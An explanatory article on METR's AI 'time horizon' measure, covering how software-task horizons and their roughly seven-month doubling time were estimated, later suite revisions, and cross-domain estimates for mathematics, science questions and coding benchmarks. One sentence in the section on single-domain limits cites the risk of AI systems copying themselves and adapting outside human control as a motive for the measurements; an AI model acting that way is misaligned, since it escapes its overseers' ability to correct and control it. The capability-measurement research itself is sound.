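# How AI Time Horizons Differ Across Domains in Length and Growth Rate

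## What a time horizon is and how the software trend was measured

A time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model has a 50% time horizon of about an hour if it succeeds on half its attempts at tasks that take skilled people about an hour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has kept a running chart of it since. The chart became famous for showing that, on software tasks, the longest time horizon of any available model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

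That trend covers a single domain, meaning a group of tasks that require similar skills. Researchers have since computed horizons for mathematics, science questions, operating a computer through its screen, driving, video and hacking, and these horizons differ widely in length and growth rate. Most of the later studies use the software study's method, so this section explains it first.

Time horizons were devised to address a problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that developers use to compare models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) points out that benchmarks saturate faster and faster, meaning that models solve nearly every task and the scores no longer tell them apart. No single benchmark could compare GPT-2, from 2019, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts both models on one scale,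 because tasks exist at every length from a second to a month.

### What the number means

Many people take a two-hour horizon to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. It doesn't. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, with human time as the yardstick, and the model's own running time does not enter into it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts new measurements, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. (An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its interaction with them.)

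An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do a full day of anyone's job. The people METR times are skilled, but they start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some issues from METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates matched predictions based on the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) likewise explains to a general audience that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI systems can displace.

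According to METR, a model that succeeds "half the time" falls somewhere between one that always succeeds on half of the tasks and one that has a 50% chance on each task. For example, METR first estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

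The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### The tasks and the people who did them

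Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven difficult machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The remaining 66, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take one to 30 seconds. The team wrote them so that models from before 2023 could succeed at some tasks.

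One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a trading-analysis tool run 30 times faster with custom code for graphics processors. A program scores every task.

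METR's human baseline measures how long people took on the same tasks and whether they succeeded. METR used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software, machine learning or security with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no usable human times.

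On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the average human time leaves out the failures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong reanalysis with code written almost entirely by AI, found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be off, but the reanalysis lacked the data to check this.

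Kwa and colleagues tested 16 AI models and counted 12 as frontier models, meaning each had a longer horizon than any earlier model. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and the team scored each attempt as a success or failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they chose a pass mark that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, this was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. They gave less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks so that no single family dominated the result.

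The method depends on models failing more often at tasks that take people longer. When Kwa and colleagues regressed the average success rate across models on the logarithm of human time, human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation (R² of roughly 0.8). This relationship may not hold in every domain. Where it does not, one can still calculate a horizon, but it means very little.

### From success rates to a horizon

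For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success. With logarithms to base 2 it reads:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))
```

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is the definition of the horizon. Each time t doubles, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a factor of e^β.

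If β = 0.6, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.6). A model with a one-hour horizon then succeeds at 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Because the decline is gradual, the same model will sometimes finish a day's work and sometimes fail at a ten-minute task.

The same slope determines the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. At β = 0.6, going from even odds to 4 to 1 takes ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of task length, so the 80% horizon should be about five times shorter than the 50% horizon (2^2.3 ≈ 5). Kwa and colleagues report a gap of 4 to 6 times, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.69 and 0.54. METR's estimates for GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5.

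Anyone who wants to rely on a model unattended will want to know its 99% horizon. If the same curve held at that success rate, the 99% horizon at β = 0.6 would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 40 seconds for GPT-5. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

A shallower slope also makes a horizon more sensitive to changes in the tasks, which will matter for other domains. If a change halves a model's odds of success at every task length, the horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.2 at β = 0.6, but by a factor of 5 at β = 0.3, where the time humans take predicts difficulty less well.

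Even on software, the curve is an approximation. Kwa and colleagues noted a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take humans 2 minutes.

### The seven-month trend

The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes, which is almost twelve doublings longer. The fitted line gives a doubling time of 207 days. Kwa and colleagues resampled task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times to get a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizons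 but barely changes how fast they grow.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this line more than the horizon of any one model because all the models face the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be hard, every horizon drops together and the growth rate still holds. Estimates for individual models do vary. The horizon for o3 was about 110 minutes in the paper, 92 minutes in the figures that tdo quoted, and 94 and then 121 minutes in two later METR lists.

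Errors in human task times can also distort growth rates. Kwa and colleagues repeated the measurement on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. They suspected the human times were the cause. SWE-bench's times are estimates of how long an engineer already familiar with the code would need, and they seem to fall furthest below contractors' times on the easiest tasks. This would make the weaker, earlier models look worse than they were and later growth look faster. An error that varies with task length can thus halve the measured doubling time, which is a concern wherever human times are estimated rather than measured.

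The team also scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. Assuming the long-run trend continued and applied to real work, the team's central estimate was that a model would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029. Most of Kwa and colleagues' uncertainty was about two things the calculation didn't include: whether the trend would change and whether benchmark tasks resemble real ones.

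### Time Horizon 1.1 and the ceiling

By the end of 2025, METR's suite had few tasks hard enough to challenge the best models. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, repaired or re-timed 53, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. The scale therefore has the least human data at the top, where the newest models score.

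The new suite left the long-run doubling time where it was and shortened the recent ones.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the long-run figure for the new suite uses their old horizons. The recent doubling times are shorter on the new suite because the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the difference between the two columns reflects the choice of tasks. The speed-up since 2024 also appears on the original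 suite, so it does not depend on the added tasks, but it is based on a small number of models.

Later estimates neared the limit of what the task suite could measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, double that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier. The confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans about eleven months of progress at one doubling every 89 days, and two years at the long-run rate. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In March 2026, METR also corrected its fitting procedure, which it said that month had lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The January figures above predate this correction.

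To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the result as the upper edge of METR's range. The result is better read as a lower bound than as a new point on the trend line.

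At the start of September, Mythos Preview was still the last entry on METR's tracker, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder set of tasks. The new set includes far longer and more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

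### A trend from one domain

The chart's tasks stayed within software, machine-learning research and security through all these revisions up to the autumn of 2026. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this restriction, writing that a time horizon is always relative to a domain, to a particular selection of tasks, and to the skill and context of the people who set the times. Yet they measured time horizons partly because of the risk that capable systems could develop chemical or biological weapons, or copy themselves and adapt outside human control, and some of that work requires skills that programming tests don't measure. METR's later comparison of domains found similar exponential growth elsewhere but quite different absolute horizons, and METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

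## How horizons were estimated from published benchmark scores

To measure software horizons, METR had to build tasks, time paid professionals attempting them, and run every model about eight times on each one. Few other domains have data like that. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which METR published in July 2025, compares nine domains with almost no new experiments. METR collected scores that others had published, estimated how long each benchmark's tasks take people, and calculated the horizon that would produce each model's score.

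Using published scores made the comparison feasible, but the data are weaker. On many benchmarks the human times are rough estimates, and on some the only published result for a model is a single percentage. Both problems make comparisons of horizons and doubling times between domains less precise.

### A success curve that allows for guessing

METR started from the software study's curve, which turns a task's human time t and a model's horizon h into a chance of success. That curve falls towards zero as tasks get longer. On a multiple-choice test success can't fall that far, because a model that picks at random among four options still gets a quarter of the answers right. METR therefore added a chance term, c:

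```
p = c + (1 − c) · σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))
```

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and β is the slope, as before. For a test with four options, c is 0.25. For tasks that nobody can pass by guessing, c is zero and the formula reduces to the one in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

Leaving out the chance term c would count lucky guesses as ability. Suppose every question on a four-option test takes an expert an hour, and a model guesses at random and scores 25%. At β = 0.6, the curve without c would give the model a horizon of 17 minutes. With c, its horizon is zero. Including c also means that a model's accuracy at its "50%" horizon is above 50%. On a four-option test, the formula gives p = 0.625 when t equals h, and luck accounts for the part above 0.5.

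Kwa and colleagues left the guessing term out of the software study, although some of their seconds-long tasks are multiple-choice, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. They found that leaving it out affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Checking these calculations against METR's site requires converting the slope to natural logarithms. METR gives the horizon at success rate p as h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope per unit of the natural logarithm of task length. A slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length corresponds to a β of about 0.87. Using 0.6 directly would make the 80% horizon ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, when the true ratio is about five.

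### Finding the horizon

The formula has two unknowns for each model, h and β. METR solved for them in different ways depending on how detailed the published scores were.

Some benchmarks come with scores for each task or for each difficulty level. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, separates easy, medium and hard ones. For these METR used maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of h and β that make the observed scores most probable. On its own tasks, METR maximises the sum

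```
Σ w · [S · log p + (1 − S) · log(1 − p)]
```

where S is the model's observed success rate on a task, p is the rate the curve predicts, and w is the task's weight.

Scores at two difficulty levels are enough to estimate both h and β. Suppose, hypothetically, that a benchmark has easy tasks that take people 4 minutes and hard ones that take 64 minutes, and a model solves 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to about 0.43 to 1 over four doublings of task length. The slope, β, is therefore about 0.56, and the curve crosses 50% at h = 22 minutes. With only the average score, 55%, many pairs of h and β would fit equally well.

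When only an overall score was available, METR set β to about 0.6, the average slope on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon h that reproduced the score. For each trial value of h, the formula predicts a success rate at each task length, and averaging these rates across the tasks gives a predicted score. The predicted score rises with h, so only one value of h matches the actual score. The calculation needs only the overall score and either a list of task lengths or an assumed distribution of them.

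There is good evidence that different models can share a slope. In March 2026 METR compared ways of fitting its software data by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting a model's results on it. Using one slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise. Nguyen and Fithian reached the same conclusion when they reanalyzed METR's data, finding that the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

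These tests compared different models on the same software tasks, though. Using 0.6 for a mathematics or computer-use benchmark also assumes that different kinds of tasks share a slope. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI performance on labour-market tasks, however, found a shallower slope than the software study did. Errors in human times can flatten a slope by mixing short and long tasks, but the 2026 study tested this explanation and found it unlikely to account for the difference.

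### What happens if the slope is wrong

As an example, an invented benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes. No one can pass a task by guessing, and only overall scores are available. The table gives the horizon that reproduces each score if β is 0.6 and if it is 1.2.

| Overall score | Horizon at β = 0.6 | Horizon at β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 min 15 s | 2 min 35 s |
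| 90% | 77 min | 29 min |
| 95% | 190 min | 47 min |

When the average score is 40%, the choice of slope hardly affects the estimated horizon. With β = 0.6, the model solves 67% of the one-minute tasks, 38% of the four-minute tasks and 15% of the 16-minute tasks, which averages to 40%. With β = 1.2, it solves 84%, 32% and 4%, with the same average. Both curves cross 50% between one and four minutes because the benchmark has tasks on either side of that point, which limits how far it can move.

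At a score of 90%, the horizon is longer than the longest task, so no tasks beyond the horizon constrain the curve. Both slopes predict that the model solves nearly all of the one-minute tasks and most of the 16-minute tasks (79% in one case, 73% in the other). Past 16 minutes, the estimate depends entirely on how fast success is assumed to fall as tasks get longer, and the two slopes give horizons that differ by a factor of 2.7. At a score of 95%, the horizons differ by a factor of four.

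Small errors in the score also change the horizon estimate more when the score is high. At β = 0.6, one more percentage point raises the horizon by about 6% when the score is around 40%, and by about 15% when it is around 90%. If faulty answer keys made 5% of the questions impossible to get right, a perfect model would score 95% and receive a horizon of about three hours. No later model could score higher, so growth would seem to stop.

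The same weakness appears in METR's own data. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon near the top of the range that METR's tasks cover. When METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better record. The curve no longer had to allow for failures on easy tasks, so it became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve changed this model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. The horizons of most other models, which were further inside the range, changed less.

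An error in the slope also affects the estimated growth rate. Suppose that models on the invented benchmark improve from 40% to 90% in 15 months. At β = 0.6, the horizon doubles 5.1 times, or once every 2.9 months. At β = 1.2, the same improvement gives 3.5 doublings, or one every 4.3 months.

If every task on a benchmark took people the same time, the effect would be larger still. The horizon would then satisfy log₂ h = log₂ t + ln(p / (1 − p)) / β, so the number of doublings between any two scores would be inversely proportional to β. Assuming a slope of 0.6 when the true slope is 1.2 would give a doubling time half the true value. If the true slope were below 0.6, the same assumption would make growth look slower than it is.

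### Where the human times came from

The quality of the human times varied a great deal between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Source of human times | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Multiple-choice science questions at graduate level | Annotations by subject experts | Experts also got questions wrong |
| OSWorld | Everyday tasks on a computer desktop | Lengths of human demonstrations | A demonstrator may be faster or slower than a typical user |
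| MATH | Competition problems at several levels | The METR author's own attempts | One person's speed |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | Rule of thumb | The gap between easy and hard problems is assumed |
| Mock AIME | Practice papers for a US mathematics competition | Rule of thumb | The gap between early and late problems is assumed |

If the times come from one person who is twice as fast as a typical contestant at everything, every horizon on the benchmark comes out half as long, but the doubling time doesn't change. Estimating the times by a rule of thumb can be a bigger problem than relying on one person's attempts, because the rule has to supply the ratio between short tasks and long ones. The actual AIME gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each on average, but the average doesn't show how much longer the last problem takes than the first.

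METR also accounted for human failures by dividing the average human time by the human success rate. A ten-minute task that half of people get right therefore counts as 20 minutes, because someone who keeps trying until they succeed would need two attempts on average. *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives people's success rate on OSWorld as about 73% and their median time as about 112 seconds, which the rule would lengthen to about two and a half minutes. The assumption of repeated attempts makes more sense for finding a setting in a menu than for answering a chemistry question, because an expert who doesn't know the answer may get it wrong every time.

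In the software study, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts, partly because many of the failures had little to do with how hard the task was. Their pay scheme rewarded contractors for guessing quickly, or for giving up early and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues also applied the horizon formula to the contractors and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low. The contractors were paid to spend up to eight hours on a task.

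This difference in treatment makes software horizons look somewhat short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which put the failed attempts back in, suggests that the effect is less than a factor of 1.5. Other conventions have effects of a similar size. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that using an arithmetic mean of people's times instead of a geometric mean would increase estimated task lengths by about 25%. These effects are small compared with the 40- to 100-fold gap METR found between visual computer use and the software and mathematics group.

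### When estimated times distort growth

An error that is larger for short tasks than for long ones is more serious, and Kwa and colleagues found one when they checked SWE-bench Verified in the software study. That benchmark gives human times only in bands, such as "under 15 minutes" or "1 to 4 hours". They converted each band to a single figure by taking the geometric mean of its ends, which made the shortest band 3.9 minutes. When they timed contractors on four tasks from that band, the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9. On two tasks from the 1-to-4-hour band, contractors averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120.

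So the annotators had underestimated the easy tasks by a factor of about eight and got the harder ones roughly right. Weaker models, which solve mainly easy tasks, lost most of their horizon:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 17 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min |

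From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

If a task's recorded time is t′ = k · t^a, where t is its true time, then k makes all tasks look longer or shorter by the same factor, and a stretches or compresses the range between short and long tasks. If β is free to adjust, a true horizon of h is recorded as k · h^a. On a log scale, k only shifts the trend line up or down, but a multiplies its slope, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by a.

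On SWE-bench Verified, the contractors' times for the two bands differ by a factor of 4 and the assumed times differ by a factor of 31, so *a* is about 2.5. With that value, the 143-day doubling time on METR's tasks would become just under 60 days on SWE-bench Verified, where Kwa and colleagues measured about 70. The match is rough, with only six timed tasks, but it suggests that the error in human times is large enough to explain the whole difference between the two measured doubling times.

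The method used to convert time ranges to minutes can also introduce stretching. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a later computer-use benchmark with 108 longer tasks, asked two annotators for a time range on each task. It took the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints. For a range of 2 to 5 hours, the midpoint is 3.5 hours and the geometric mean of the ends is 3.2 hours, so the choice hardly matters. For a range of 1 to 15 minutes, the midpoint is 8 minutes and the geometric mean is 3.9 minutes. A benchmark with many short tasks in wide ranges will therefore show faster growth if it uses the geometric mean of the ends instead of the midpoint.

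### Inferring human times from the models' results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) objects that METR's comparison depends on rules made up for each benchmark and on strong assumptions about how its tasks are structured. It proposes a method that doesn't require timing people on new benchmarks. The method uses item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing that estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

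Liu and colleagues gave each task a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and gave each model an ability. They estimated all of these together from results on several benchmarks. They then used METR's 170 tasks to convert difficulty into human time, finding that each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time (R² = 0.81). They applied the same conversion to other benchmarks to predict a human time for every task without timing anyone. They report that the predicted times agree well with the available human annotations on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They estimate that the frontier horizon doubles about every six months.

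This method is useful for extending the software trend to similar tasks, but much less useful for comparing domains. If models are bad at clicking on a screen, a task that takes a person two minutes will look difficult, and the conversion will assign it the human time of an equally difficult software task, perhaps an hour. The models' horizon on screen tasks will then match their horizon on software, because the method relies on the assumption that difficulty and human time are related in the same way in every domain. METR's estimates may be cruder, but they don't depend on the models' results, so they can show that models do worse in one domain than in another.

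### From horizons to doubling times

METR's trend for each domain includes only frontier models. METR fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, to the logarithms of these models' horizons over time. The slope of the spline is the number of doublings per year, and one divided by that slope is the doubling time in years.

A spline can be steeper in one year than in another, unlike the straight line used in the software study, so a doubling time taken from a spline applies only to the period it covers. A recent doubling time from a spline is better compared with the software trend since 2024 than with the average doubling time of seven months.

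The frontier filter can also select models that scored high by luck. A new model that is exactly as able as the previous record-holder counts as a new frontier model if it happens to score three points higher, but is dropped if it scores three points lower. On a nearly saturated benchmark, where three points can mean a much longer horizon, this can add growth that isn't real.

METR excluded benchmarks with an estimated β below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the human time reduces a model's odds of success by only about a fifth, and the 80% horizon is 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Human time then predicts difficulty too poorly for a horizon to be worth calculating. This test requires scores by task or difficulty level, so where METR had to assume that β was 0.6, it could not use the same scores to check whether the true slope was too low. Driving data don't consist of tasks that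 a system passes or fails, so METR used a separate calculation for that domain.

### How far the growth rates can be trusted

To test how errors in the human times affect the software trend, Kwa and colleagues at METR multiplied each task's length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread in people's times, then refitted the trend. METR reports that this had minimal impact. It also says that even an error that grows with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

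Published benchmarks usually cover a narrower range of task lengths, so errors in estimated length distort the growth rate more. Suppose someone overestimates the length of the longest tasks by a factor of four relative to the shortest, which adds two doublings to the range. If the true range is 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings, growth looks about 15% faster than it is. If the tasks run from 1 to 16 minutes, the true range is four doublings, and the same error makes growth look 50% faster.

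An error of that size is quite possible. METR compared its staff's estimates with the times people later recorded and concluded that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Single timed attempts are somewhat more accurate, with 80% within a factor of three. The rules of thumb for LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME assign times to whole groups of problems, so there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate than METR's estimates for individual tasks.

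Random errors in task lengths also inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those that someone has overestimated. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added extra noise to its task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. When it fitted one slope for all models, Opus 4.6's horizon was lower before the correction, at a little over eight hours, and the correction reduced it by only 6%. A fixed slope like the one METR assumed for overall scores may therefore reduce this kind of error, provided the slope is right.

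Estimating a time horizon requires enough tasks of about that length, not just a large number of tasks overall. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which frontier models advanced during 2025. Many published benchmarks have hundreds of questions, which makes their scores more precise, but those scores still can't locate a two-hour horizon if every question takes less than half an hour.

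Even if the human times were exact, two domains could have different doubling times because models have reached different horizons in each. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty on METR's tasks hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has shown that mathematics or computer use has a similar range where difficulty hardly rises. If one does, its doubling time will be short while models pass through that range and longer afterwards, even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

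Errors in the assumed slope or the guessed human times could account for the whole difference between a doubling time of three months in one domain and five months in another. A 40-fold gap between the horizons themselves is much harder to explain this way, because the human times for a whole benchmark would have to be wrong by a factor of about 40.

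## Results for programming, mathematics and science questions

METR's July 2025 comparison found that the best models had broadly similar time horizons on programming, mathematics contests and science questions. Its summary gives a range of 50 to more than 200 minutes, with horizons doubling every two to six months. Its conclusion gives a range of 30 to more than 200 minutes. This discrepancy matters little because the lower limits differ by less than a factor of two, which is within the likely error of most of the estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

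The spread in doubling times matters more. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. If two domains at opposite ends of METR's range started a year with equal horizons, one horizon could be 16 times as long as the other by the end.

### The 2025 figures by benchmark

| Benchmark | A typical task | Best horizon | Doubling time |
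|---|---|---|---|
| METR suite | Repair, extend or speed up a piece of software | About 110 min (o3) | 207 days since 2019; 143 days for 2024 models |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported fault in an open-source project | 51 min (o1) | About 70 days |
| LiveCodeBench | Write a program that solves a contest problem | Within METR's range for the group | 2 to 6 months |
| MATH | Solve a school competition problem | Within METR's range for the group | 2 to 6 months |
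| Mock AIME | Find the whole-number answer to a hard contest problem | Within METR's range for the group | About 3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Pick one of four answers to a graduate-level science question | About 110 min (Gemini 2.5 Pro, preliminary) | 2 to 6 months |

The figures for METR's own suite are the most reliable because most of the human times are measured. Even so, the 207-day doubling time may be too long for recent models, because Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lies further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

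On SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a code repository and a description of a bug, and its fix has to pass the project's tests. The 70-day doubling time is based on only six models, and the annotators' errors on the easiest tasks probably make it too short. The benchmark is also poorly suited to measuring long horizons, because annotators estimated that only three of its 500 tasks would take more than four hours. The six-month doubling time from Liu and colleagues only weakly confirms METR's trend, because they calibrated their task lengths using METR's tasks.

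LiveCodeBench scores programs objectively by checking whether they return the right output for a set of test inputs. But the human times come from a rule of thumb, so the benchmark supports a horizon of roughly an hour or more for contest programming better than it supports any particular doubling time.

The human times for MATH come from one person's attempts, but by 2025 the models' high scores were a larger problem. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new mathematics contests, describes MATH as largely saturated, so the best models' horizons on it depend mostly on the assumed slope.

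The Mock AIME is a practice exam for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour contest for strong school students. *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a set of 45 problems from three of these exams. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps. The problems are harder than those at Level 5 of MATH.

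METR's adjustment for human failures allows a three-hour exam with 15 problems to produce horizons of an hour or more. If a problem takes contestants 15 minutes and only one in ten gets it right, METR counts it as 150 minutes long. The adjustment also affects the growth rate. An earlier estimate, made without the adjustment or results for individual questions, was that horizons on mathematics contests grew about 50-fold in a year, doubling roughly every two months.

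The three-month figure is still uncertain. Each of the 45 problems is worth 2.2 percentage points, and at a score of around 90%, one more correct answer could lengthen the estimated horizon by about a third. Models may also have seen old contest problems during training, as *MathArena* confirmed for the official 2024 AIME. Newer models have had more opportunity to train on any given exam, so this contamination would tend to make growth look faster.

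GPQA Diamond has better data on human times than the contest benchmarks because its times come from subject experts. But the slope between human time and model success on GPQA has weakened, so human time now predicts less well which questions models miss. Scores were already close to their ceiling in 2025, and by May 2026 Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had called the benchmark "clearly saturated".

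### Is software typical?

METR inferred from the agreement between these benchmarks that its software figures are "likely not an outlier". The agreement is a good answer to the objection that METR might have happened to choose tasks that suit language models. Other people wrote the contest problems and science questions for other purposes, and models reached horizons of similar length on them.

The agreement among the six benchmarks is much weaker evidence about work in general. All six present their tasks as text, supply nearly everything needed to solve them, and have answers that a program can check. Epoch AI describes almost the same combination as standard for reasoning benchmarks, whose tasks are text only, easy to grade, and solvable by human experts in several hours. If these features make tasks easy for models, the six benchmarks will agree even if most work is far harder for models.

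Epoch AI tested models on a task that still had short, easily checked answers but required looking at pictures. Its staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%. Informal trials suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour, although Epoch AI had no rigorous human baseline. By the time of this test, METR had estimated a 12-hour software horizon for Claude Opus 4.6.

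METR's own tasks are narrow in other ways. None requires using a mouse or cooperating with other people or agents. On Kwa and colleagues' 16-point messiness scale, the longer tasks average 3.2 and none scores above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the models' average success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. If this trend stayed linear, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of average messiness would almost never succeed on a task that scores 9. That extrapolation goes beyond the data, but it does show how far a research paper is from any task in the suite. Kwa and colleagues also caution that they picked the messiness factors partly because they expected them to trouble current models.

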